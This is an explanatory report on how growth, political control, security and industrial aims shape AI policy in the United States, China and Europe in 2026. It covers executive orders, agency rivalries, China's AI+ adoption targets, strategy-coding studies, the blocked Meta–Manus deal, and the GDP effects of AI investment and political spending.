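# How growth, control and defence goals shape AI policy in the United States, China and Europe

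## Who sets AI policy in Washington, Beijing and Europe

AI policy consists of the laws, orders, budgets and trade rules that governments use to shape how artificial intelligence is built, sold and used. The United States, China and the countries of Europe use it to pursue economic growth, political control, military strength, independence from foreign suppliers and protection from disasters. One measure often serves several of these aims, but sometimes they conflict and policymakers have to choose between them.

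On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump called off the signing of an order on voluntary government testing of powerful AI models because he thought it might get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). On 2 June he signed a weaker version. It cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30 but otherwise changed little, according to the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Who had the power to make that trade-off between safety and speed, and what did they stand to gain or lose?

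An incentive is anything that makes a choice more or less rewarding for the person who makes it, such as a promotion or a lost election. An incentive structure is the full set of rewards and penalties that decision-makers face. A senator voting on an AI bill, for example, has to think about voters who fear for their jobs and donors who own AI shares, whatever aims the senator announces. A stated goal is an aim that a government declares in a strategy, law or speech. In 2017, for example, China's cabinet, the State Council, declared the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

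A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic limited its release because the model was good at finding ways into other people's computers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run, like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Compute means the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. An export control is a rule that requires a licence to sell certain goods or services abroad. The best-known are the American limits on selling advanced AI chips to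 China.

### Washington

The president can change American AI policy faster than anyone else, since an executive order needs no vote. But the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order when he returned to office in 2025. Executive orders direct federal agencies, and a president generally needs powers that Congress has already granted to put new duties on companies.

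A president's political incentives on AI are harder to identify. Trump's coalition includes technology investors who oppose regulation and populists who distrust Silicon Valley. In May 2026 his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies asked him in an open letter to have powerful models tested and approved before release. A poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute put support for such testing at 79%. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so the exact figure calls for some caution, but Kahn points to other polls in which most Republicans also fear what AI will do to jobs. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for the delay, while a source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the reason was that he "just hates regulation". Both explanations may be true, and this one decision is not enough to tell how much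 each mattered.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) focus more on how the president makes decisions than on his motives. They argue that the White House has no reliable way to work through disagreements about frontier models, so policy depends on whoever spoke to the president last. They look to Congress for a more stable approach.

Congress can bind companies, set budgets and override the states, but it has passed no major AI law. Its members answer to home districts and donors, and voters seldom punish a member who lets a bill die. Congress also refused to pass a clause the administration wanted to stop states from legislating on AI, according to CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026). (CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft.) Trump then ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws systematically.

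States, led by California and New York, had moved to fill the gap. California received $218 billion in private AI investment in 2025, more than three-quarters of the American total, according to Stanford University's AI Index figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Its legislators therefore regulate an industry that their state relies on for revenue, and a company that sells nationwide may find it easier to follow California's rules everywhere than to build two products. This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic lobby for the state laws they prefer, as Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes.

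Commerce has the most awkward job of the federal departments because it both promotes American exports and decides which ones need a licence. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models that companies hand over voluntarily. Treasury became involved through the banks. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, summoned Wall Street's chief executives to warn them about Mythos, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces and contains the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

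Authority over a new subject brings a department staff, money and influence with the president. Kahn, drawing on the Washington Post, describes a heated dispute between Commerce and the intelligence agencies over who should test frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets the NSA's director decide which models fall under the voluntary scheme and gives Commerce only a consulting role in that part of the order. A good part of such a dispute can be about which agency gains authority, even when it looks from outside like a debate about safety.

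A few companies also influence AI policy. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and no federal AI plan can make much progress without them. But AI companies do not always agree on policy. OpenAI and Anthropic had signalled support for the May draft, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, called the president to argue against it. Press accounts mentioned similar calls from Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk denied the story and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that a developer that submits its model for testing releases it later than one that does not. Each company's view of a rule therefore depends partly on how the rule affects its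 rivals.

### Beijing

In China, the Communist Party's top leaders, the Politburo Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, set the direction of AI policy, and the State Council turns it into plans. CERRE finds this direction unusually steady. The 2017 plan set targets for China to catch up in AI and then lead. In August 2025 the State Council followed with an "AI+" programme to spread AI through industry, services and government, and in March 2026 the legislature included the programme in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. China's top leaders face no contested election, but they need growth and public order, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford, quoted by CERRE, calls central to the leadership's survival.

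The bodies below them have narrower tasks. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the writing of the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI that China issued between 2021 and 2023. An official there probably has more to lose from one forbidden chatbot answer than to gain from several successful start-ups. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and steers investment in infrastructure such as power lines and data centres. It has more reason to favour growth, because its officials succeed when projects get built and targets are met. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and can claim credit when a Chinese laboratory manages without a foreign component.

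In China, provinces and cities control much of the land and money. Local leaders are appointed by Party superiors, who consider economic results as well as order, and a new AI park is a result those superiors can see when they visit. If dozens of cities back the same industry, price wars and idle capacity can follow. The current five-year plan warns against ruinous competition.

CERRE treats China's private companies as instruments of the state with little power of their own, which seems somewhat too strong. As CERRE itself acknowledges, the government cracked down on large internet companies in the early 2020s, then appears to have given them more room because it needed growth. It cannot simply command companies whose growth it needs. Outsiders also see far less of the bargaining in Beijing than in Washington, so accounts of a Chinese ministry's motives, including this one, rely heavily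 on what its job is.

### Brussels, the national capitals and London

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposes laws, which the member governments and the European Parliament then amend and pass. Its power comes from the single market of 27 countries, where it enforces competition law and parts of the EU AI Act. Its budget is only around 1% of the EU's income. Regulation is therefore the tool that Commission officials can use without first asking member governments for money, which gives them a reason to favour it that has little to do with their views on AI.

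The Commission depends on others when it wants to build something. On 30 November 2026 its envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a blueprint for getting AI into European industry by 2030. The plan is non-binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). One target is for Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, as Cuomo reported in *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (2026). National treasuries and private investors would have to provide most of the money.

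The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act does not cover military systems, so France, Germany and Poland each decide what AI their forces buy and from whom. Their ministers answer to national voters and look after national companies, as France does with the model developer Mistral, so a minister can support a common European rule in principle and still fight hard over which companies it burdens.

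Britain left the EU in 2020 and makes its own AI and defence policy. Google owns its most famous AI laboratory, DeepMind. But the British government has unusual technical knowledge through its AI Security Institute, which tests American frontier models and found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos. Testing before release depends largely on the companies' consent, so British ministers have good reason to stay on friendly terms with them and with Washington. CERRE places Britain with Canada, Japan and Singapore among the "middle powers", which prefer flexible international rules partly because the strongest AI companies are foreign-owned.

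### Starting positions in late 2026

The distribution of models, chips, money and customers affects what each government can credibly threaten or offer. The model figures below come from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The chip figures come from Epoch AI's count based on customs and production data, except the EU figure, which comes from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. Revenue is used as a proxy for users.

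| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Every one since 2023 | None; seven months behind on average, 2023–2025 | None |
| Chips (share of world AI compute) | 72% | About 10% | Under 5% (EU) |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | – |
| Users (AI revenue) | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much as China's six leading AI firms | Six leading firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic | – |

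Each row leaves out some detail. On Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind in March 2026, a much smaller gap than a seven-month lag would imply. A lag of several months matters a great deal in cyber operations but hardly at all in a customer-service chatbot.

The chip shares are inexact. MUFG puts China's at 15%, but smuggling makes any count uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The shares also reflect where chips are located rather than where they are made. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, so the American lead depends on factories about a hundred miles from the Chinese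 coast. China's own production is still small, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The 23 to 1 ratio in private investment overstates the American advantage because it leaves out money from Chinese state funds, as CIW News' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* notes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that worldwide capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Revenue figures leave out people who use a free app or run an open-weight model on their own machines. Chinese policy favours open release, so China's share of users is likely to be well above its share of sales.

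Europe's thin column does not necessarily mean that Europe is losing. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, written at an Austrian institute in cooperation with the country's defence ministry, argues that there are two contests. The United States and China compete for first place, where being second counts for little. Every other state can get AI good enough for most strategic purposes without building a frontier model, because open models catch up within months. Epoch AI's measurements support this premise, showing that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. But Späth adds that open models could stop catching up if the leading companies find ways to keep others from copying their models. On this view, a European minister has less reason than an American one to give up other aims to pursue first place, and more reason to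 worry about who could cut off the supply of models.

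## How to tell what a government wants from AI

Governments seldom publish a ranking of their aims, so outsiders have to infer one from a government's documents, its spending and the choices it makes when two aims conflict. Published strategies are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are probably also the easiest to misread.

### What governments write

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) compares 20 national strategies from an OECD database. Two researchers separately read each strategy and marked which of twelve objectives it contained. Their initial agreement was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Economic competitiveness appeared in 95% of the strategies, scientific leadership in 90%, responsible AI in 85% and national security in only 45%.

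Azin and Zandhessami also measured how fully each strategy developed its objectives, such as by setting out specific measures and resources. Strategies usually covered competitiveness in detail. Almost as many included ethics, but often with little detail, which Azin and Zandhessami take as a possible sign of "ethics washing". They describe trends up to 2025, but the newest strategy in their list dates from September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The 45% figure for national security is therefore a poor guide to what governments want now.

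A second study uses newer documents. In *How countries write their AI futures*, an LSE Business Review article, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest flagship strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They did not rely on keywords, so strategies with different vocabulary could score alike. They then grouped countries with similar profiles and found four clusters.

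| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece |
| Low-salience (little on any theme) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

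EU members appear in all four clusters, and the countries grouped most closely with China include two democracies, India and Japan. If there were distinct American, European and Chinese ways of governing AI, one would expect the clusters to form around them.

Unlike Antoine and Chalmers, Du (2025) did find the three familiar models, after coding documents from the EU, the United States, China and the engineering association IEEE for a doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*. Binding legislation, for instance, made up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Du included laws and executive orders and asked mainly how governments regulate, while Antoine and Chalmers also scored what governments want AI to deliver. Du's study also covered only three governments, so it could not show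 that Japan's strategy resembles China's.

None of these counts measures priorities well. Officials write a strategy to please investors, voters, allies and other ministries, and they can easily add another aim to the list. Nearly every government names growth, so the word hardly helps to tell them apart. CERRE likewise finds much the same objectives in every jurisdiction it compares, and finds that governments differ in how they trade them off.

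The results also depend on the categories. Neither study has one for political control, which few governments would list as an objective anyway, and Antoine and Chalmers have none for national security. China's place beside Japan reflects only eight civilian themes, so censorship and military spending could not have changed it. A cluster's label may also fit some of its members badly. The American cluster's label includes climate, yet the Trump administration has ordered agencies to weaken environmental protections so that data centres get built, according to Data & Society (2026), a research institute critical of the industry. The choice of document matters as well. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, and they point out that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map.

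Strategies are still worth reading because they show which aims a government expects its audiences to reward, and a change of wording from one to the next can be an early sign of a change in policy. In China, a plan with targets is also an instruction to officials, so it probably predicts behaviour better than an American strategy does.

### What they spend

Spending helps show what a government wants because money spent on one goal can't be spent on another, whereas a strategy can promise everything. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion in incentives for chip factories and a 25% tax credit for investment in them, according to *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (Huq, 2025), a review of three books on the subject. Sums this large are good evidence that Washington badly wanted chip factories at home.

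They are weaker evidence of a government's motives. The same factory could bring jobs to Arizona, supply the armed forces and protect the country against the loss of Taiwan's chips. About $2 billion was for older types of chip used in both cars and defence systems. Governments also announce more spending than they fund. Huq notes that Congress appropriated only 81% of the funds that the act had authorised.

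Comparing aims is even harder, because some cost the government very little. When a rule requires chatbot companies to censor answers or test for dangerous abilities, the companies pay most of the cost. Ranking a government's aims by its budget would therefore place control and safety too low.

### What they give up

A revealed priority is the aim a government favours when two of its aims conflict. Economists study shoppers in a similar way, giving more weight to what people buy than to what they say they like.

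The Trump administration faced such a conflict in 2026. It had called in its Action Plan for the whole world to adopt American AI, and had set up a programme to promote exports. Then it told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that this badly damaged the export plan. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. The administration accepted that damage, presumably to keep adversaries from using powerful models.

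The decision shows at most that security outranked exports for two models at one moment. It doesn't show what the administration would have done if it had stood to lose most of the foreign market. A choice reveals a priority only if the people who made it knew what they were giving up, and these officials may not have known. Kerry describes the administration's AI policy that spring as a series of "haphazard lurches". The evidence is stronger when a government chooses the same aim several times, under different officials and with more to lose each time.

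### Market, state and rights

Anu Bradford has made the best-known attempt to say what each power falls back on in such conflicts. *Digital Empires* (Bradford, 2024) describes the American model as market-driven, protecting free speech and incentives to innovate, with the government expected to step in mainly for national security. It describes China's model as state-driven, with the Communist Party using technology for both growth and control. For years the party left companies lightly regulated while they carried out surveillance and censorship on its behalf. The EU's model is described as rights-driven, with rules meant to protect privacy, dignity and a fair market. Bradford has since applied the scheme to AI, saying in a talk summarised in Silverchair's *The Global Battle to Regulate Technology* that in the American model governance "is handed to the tech companies themselves".

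Bradford claims that each power tends to return to its core principle when a trade-off becomes serious. Critics sometimes take this to mean that markets always win in America and rights always win in Europe, which Bradford expressly denies. It is a theory of revealed priorities, and it fits some cases. China's leaders used antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's most successful companies, when they came to see them as too powerful. The Anthropic cutoff is also consistent with the theory, since the market-driven model allows for national security concerns.

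Other American decisions are harder to fit in. Huq looks at what governments do rather than what they say, and finds that Washington has long subsidised its technology companies, from military contracts in Silicon Valley's early days to the chip factories. Under Trump the government has gone further. *The Big AI State*, a brief by Chen (2026) for Data & Society, describes how Washington reduces the risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets for American AI infrastructure and buys shares in key suppliers. Fried, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, adds that OpenAI accepted government supervision of the release of GPT-5.6. CERRE concludes that federal policy has moved closer to China's model.

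Europe's record is also mixed. Huq cites a campaign group's count that, five years after the EU's data protection law took effect, national authorities had not decided about 85% of the complaints they had received. The founding treaties of the 1950s were about economic integration and did not mention individual rights. Bradford acknowledges that Greece, Hungary and Spain have used spyware against political opponents. The EU has also delayed some of its AI rules to help its companies compete.

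Huq thinks the Chinese model holds up best, but only if it is defined by the government's methods. Nearly every government wants growth and social peace, but China differs in how routinely it uses digital tools on its whole population for political control. Huq also objects, more broadly, that a theory about tendencies can explain away almost any counterexample. That seems right, and it is a reason to use Bradford's models to predict particular decisions. Tested that way, "market-driven" describes US federal AI policy in 2026 poorly, and "rights-driven" describes the EU's laws better than their enforcement.

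### Three explanations of one decision

Even when a choice reveals a government's priority clearly, the reason for the choice can still be uncertain. The simplest explanation treats the state as a single actor that compares its options and picks the one that best serves its interests. This explanation is popular with people who study foreign governments because it requires little inside knowledge.

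Graham Allison challenged it in *Essence of Decision*, a 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that big organisations act largely by routine and that officials bargain with one another, each seeing the problem from their own department's point of view, so the outcome may be something none of them wanted. Kerry gives an example from 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance. The discussion had been entirely about national security, and Kerry, then acting secretary of commerce, annoyed people at the White House by raising the losses American companies would suffer abroad.

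Robert Putnam's 1988 article on "two-level games" is about leaders who negotiate with foreign governments and with their own supporters at the same time. His main concept is the win-set, which is all the agreements that would get enough support at home. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A narrow win-set can help a negotiator, because a president who says "Congress will never accept that" may get better terms, but one that is too narrow prevents any deal. What leaders do in one negotiation also affects the other. After the Snowden leaks, Barack Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to US citizens. Kerry recalls that this alarmed everyone else.

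A small Chinese decision shows how the three explanations differ. On 27 April 2026 the NDRC, China's planning agency, prohibited a foreign takeover of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with many steps). The agency's one-line statement did not name the buyer, Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Manus began in China but had moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta had announced the $2 billion purchase the previous December, according to ICT Business' *China Blocks Meta Acquisition of Manus*. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks the decision was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under investment rules from 2021.

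If China acted as a single state, it gave up foreign capital to keep AI talent and technology out of American hands. In the same weeks, Chinese agencies told two other AI companies, Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). This is good evidence for the single-state reading, because a general policy would produce that pattern. Such a policy should also lead Beijing to treat similar deals alike in future, whichever agency handles them.

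Allison would look for an explanation in the NDRC itself. The agency houses the office that reviews foreign investment, and a public ban shows every Chinese founder that they need the agency's permission. ICT Business reports that several agencies assessed the deal, so they at least had an opportunity to disagree. Internal papers showing that another ministry wanted to approve the sale with conditions would be strong evidence for this explanation.

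On Putnam's account, China's leaders may have wanted something to trade with Washington, or a way to show firmness at home. The clearest sign of bargaining would be an offer to let the sale go ahead in return for looser chip controls. The reports on the deal mention no such offer, and by August Manus was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). A one-line statement is also an odd way to show firmness at home, though it might suit leaders who wanted to avoid a public quarrel with the United States.

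State interest is therefore the explanation that best fits the available facts, but partly because so little of Beijing's internal bargaining is visible that a Chinese decision nearly always looks like the choice of a single actor. Washington's bargaining is easier to see, so the same amount of infighting could easily look like disorder there and strategy in Beijing.

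## Economic growth as a goal in the United States and China

Nearly every government wants economic growth from AI, but that can mean different things. Output can rise this year because companies are building data centres. It can rise over the next ten or twenty years because ordinary businesses learn to produce more per hour of work. A country's companies can also lead the new industry and profit from selling chips, models and cloud services to everyone else. A data centre in Virginia gives electricians work as soon as building starts and may help Microsoft compete, but an insurer in Ohio gains from it only after changing how it handles claims.

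Timing matters to politicians because construction shows up in the statistics before the next election, while higher productivity may not show up until those who funded it have left office.

### Being first or spreading faster

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that slow gains across the whole economy matter more to national power than leading the newest industries. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares three industrial revolutions to explain why one country pulled ahead in each. Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which almost every industry can use, whereas the usual explanation is that the leading country dominated the newest industries. General-purpose technologies take decades to bring economic gains because businesses have to reorganise around them and find people with the right skills. Economists call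 the spread of such technologies through the economy diffusion, as distinct from invention.

Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits American manufacturers' use of machine tools and standard parts to make a wide range of goods, and the country's many schools for mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japanese companies beat American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to take first place. It never did, Ding argues, because American businesses used computers more widely and could hire more software engineers.

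Three revolutions are a small sample, and the United States had other advantages, including its size. But the theory clearly predicts that the country with the most businesses and workers able to use fairly good AI models will gain more than the country with the best model. Ding has also rated China much lower on diffusion than on invention, so the theory does not imply that China will win.

The main reply is that AI may be the first general-purpose technology that can improve itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated AI researchers could make a decade of progress in a year or less, so a lead of a few months might become decisive. AI agents might also speed up diffusion by supplying the skills that businesses lack.

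The available data don't settle this. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) report that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. They also find that productivity trends have changed little in American industries, whether their exposure to AI is high, medium or low. One explanation they suggest is that a programmer who writes code faster doesn't make a company more productive if other work is holding it up. Ding would expect productivity to change little at this stage, but Aschenbrenner's argument depends only on AI speeding up research inside a few companies, which would barely show up in productivity figures for whole industries.

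### Washington's growth policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers all three meanings of growth. It contains more than 90 recommendations under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. For construction, it recommends faster permits and the use of federal land for data centres and power plants. For the new industry, it recommends exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software. Consistent with Ding's view, it also says that slow adoption in large organisations, rather than a shortage of good models, is holding AI back. Its remedies include test sites where companies can try AI under relaxed rules. But the plan sets no national target for how many businesses should use AI by a given year.

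The plan also suggested that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a freeze on such laws from a budget bill, so the order had to rely on existing powers. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked for a draft federal law to override state laws, with exceptions for child safety and a few other subjects.

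The administration argues that fifty sets of state rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups, and slow the country down against China. Compliance costs are real, but there is little sign so far that they have driven investment away. California has been among the most active states in regulating AI, and it still attracts most of the country's private AI investment. Most of the companies were there before the rules, so this shows only that the rules have not yet been burdensome enough to make them leave.

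### How much growth AI has added

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to *China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings commentary by the China specialist Kyle Chan. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates from company guidance that their plans for capital spending of all kinds had grown to between $720 billion and $740 billion by the end of October. In 2025 the same four companies and Oracle spent $412 billion, or 1.31% of American GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Company totals like these include some spending on things other than AI.

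It is harder to say how much of this investment counts as growth. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from what it spends. If a company installs a $100 server and $90 of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 and imports by $90, so GDP rises by only $10. Many of the most dramatic claims about AI and growth don't subtract imports. For example, the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in technology and software made up 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, a figure cited in Knightley's analysis for the bank ING, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*

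Soto and his co-authors at the Federal Reserve add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computing equipment, then subtract net imports. They attribute to AI 0.73 percentage points, or about 35%, of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts alone reduced AI's contribution by 0.45 points. Knightley reaches a similar share for the second quarter. His broadest measure, before subtracting imports, attributes 50% of growth over the year to AI, and a narrower one, after subtracting them, attributes 36%. Both methods count some software and office computers unrelated to AI, which is partly why Knightley rounds down to a third.

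In the newest data, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from a first estimate of 3.4%, partly because AI investment was stronger, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. But statisticians also revised imports of computers and chips upwards. Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), finds that the investment and the imports were about equal in size. By this calculation, AI investment added almost nothing to growth that quarter, apart from the construction of data centres and power stations, which it doesn't separate out. A single quarter doesn't establish a trend, because imports can jump when a few large shipments arrive.

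Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much bigger the US economy is than it would have been if spending on the AI build-out had stayed on its earlier trend. That spending has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the extra consumer spending caused by the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%.

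Furman warns that this is one model and that it leaves out any productivity gains, which so far seem small and debatable. His result and Knightley's are compatible, because a third of one year's growth is a small part of the economy. But politicians can make a much more persuasive claim by citing a third of this year's growth than by citing 0.3% of GDP.

### Who would pay for a slowdown

Furman estimates that if AI construction stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. That would be unpleasant but far from a recession. The model behind this estimate is largely fitted to past decades, so it could understate the damage from a panic in which lenders and investors all withdrew their money at once.

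A rule that delayed new AI models would probably harm the president who approved it more than it harmed GDP. Household financial assets have grown from $109 trillion to $142 trillion since ChatGPT came out, according to Knightley, who estimates that the AI-driven rise in share prices now adds about $144 billion a year to consumer spending. The richest fifth of households own 72% of American wealth, and campaign donors are likely to be among them. The president could face angry donors, a falling stock market and worse growth figures within weeks, while a disaster that the rule had prevented would never make the news. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that on 29 October, when the first estimate of third-quarter growth came out, Trump told reporters on his way to a rally in South Carolina that the country was "doing unbelievably well".

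But the boom has also hurt some voters. Rainey notes that data centres displaced home building, which shrank in the same quarter. This is partly because heavy spending raises interest rates, which makes mortgages more expensive. Furman calculates that construction of factories fell by 22% and of offices by 13% over the past year. In a monthly survey that Knightley cites, employers had also given AI as their most common reason for announced layoffs for five months in a row, although some may blame AI because doing so pleases investors. On election day in November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

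AI companies and their investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate. These groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit in February, as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported.

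The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against a single candidate, Alex Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, was running in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then mostly avoided close races, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. However, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. According to Stan, she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

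These results suggest that the AI industry's political spending could not make AI popular, but it may still make legislators more cautious. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent to defeat a state legislator might decide to sponsor a different bill, and election results would not show that effect.

### China's adoption targets

China's AI+ programme makes the spread of AI central to growth policy. It aims for more than 70% of the country to use new AI-enabled devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Its six areas are science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. By 2035, the plan aims for China to have what it calls an intelligent economy and society.

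The emphasis fits Ding's theory, but the targets are vague because the State Council did not specify how officials should measure adoption. The 70% target would be extremely ambitious if it meant businesses that had reorganised their work around AI. Local officials have good reason to prefer an easier measure, such as counting every new phone with an AI assistant. By that measure, China may reach 70% simply because people replace their old phones.

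The careers of China's local leaders depend partly on economic growth. In a 2005 study, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Their data ended in 1995, and Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu later found that connections to top leaders mattered more than growth for reaching the Party's highest ranks. On either finding, ambitious local leaders have a reason to take up whatever the central leadership is promoting, because doing so can show both results and loyalty.

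Liaoning, a north-eastern province that grew rich on steel and heavy machinery and then declined, has set a target of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) for AI. A round number is easy for superiors to check, but local officials can also reach it easily by relabelling companies. A machine-tool maker that adds a camera and some software can become an AI company on paper. In 2017 Liaoning's governor admitted that local officials had inflated the province's fiscal figures for several years.

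Duplication between provinces also worries the national leadership. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The electric-car industry illustrates the problem. About 80% of the competition for Chinese industrial subsidies takes place at local level, and carmakers' total profits from electric vehicles fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Cheap cars for buyers and a large export industry offset some of the waste, but unused data-centre capacity is harder to export.

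Jobs are also a concern in China. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was close to 19% in August 2025, when the AI+ plan came out. Under the plan, officials are to assess the risks to employment and favour uses of AI that create work. A mayor who brings in robots to meet an adoption target may therefore fail to protect jobs, and unemployed graduates are a problem for public order as well as for growth.

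### The state as venture capitalist

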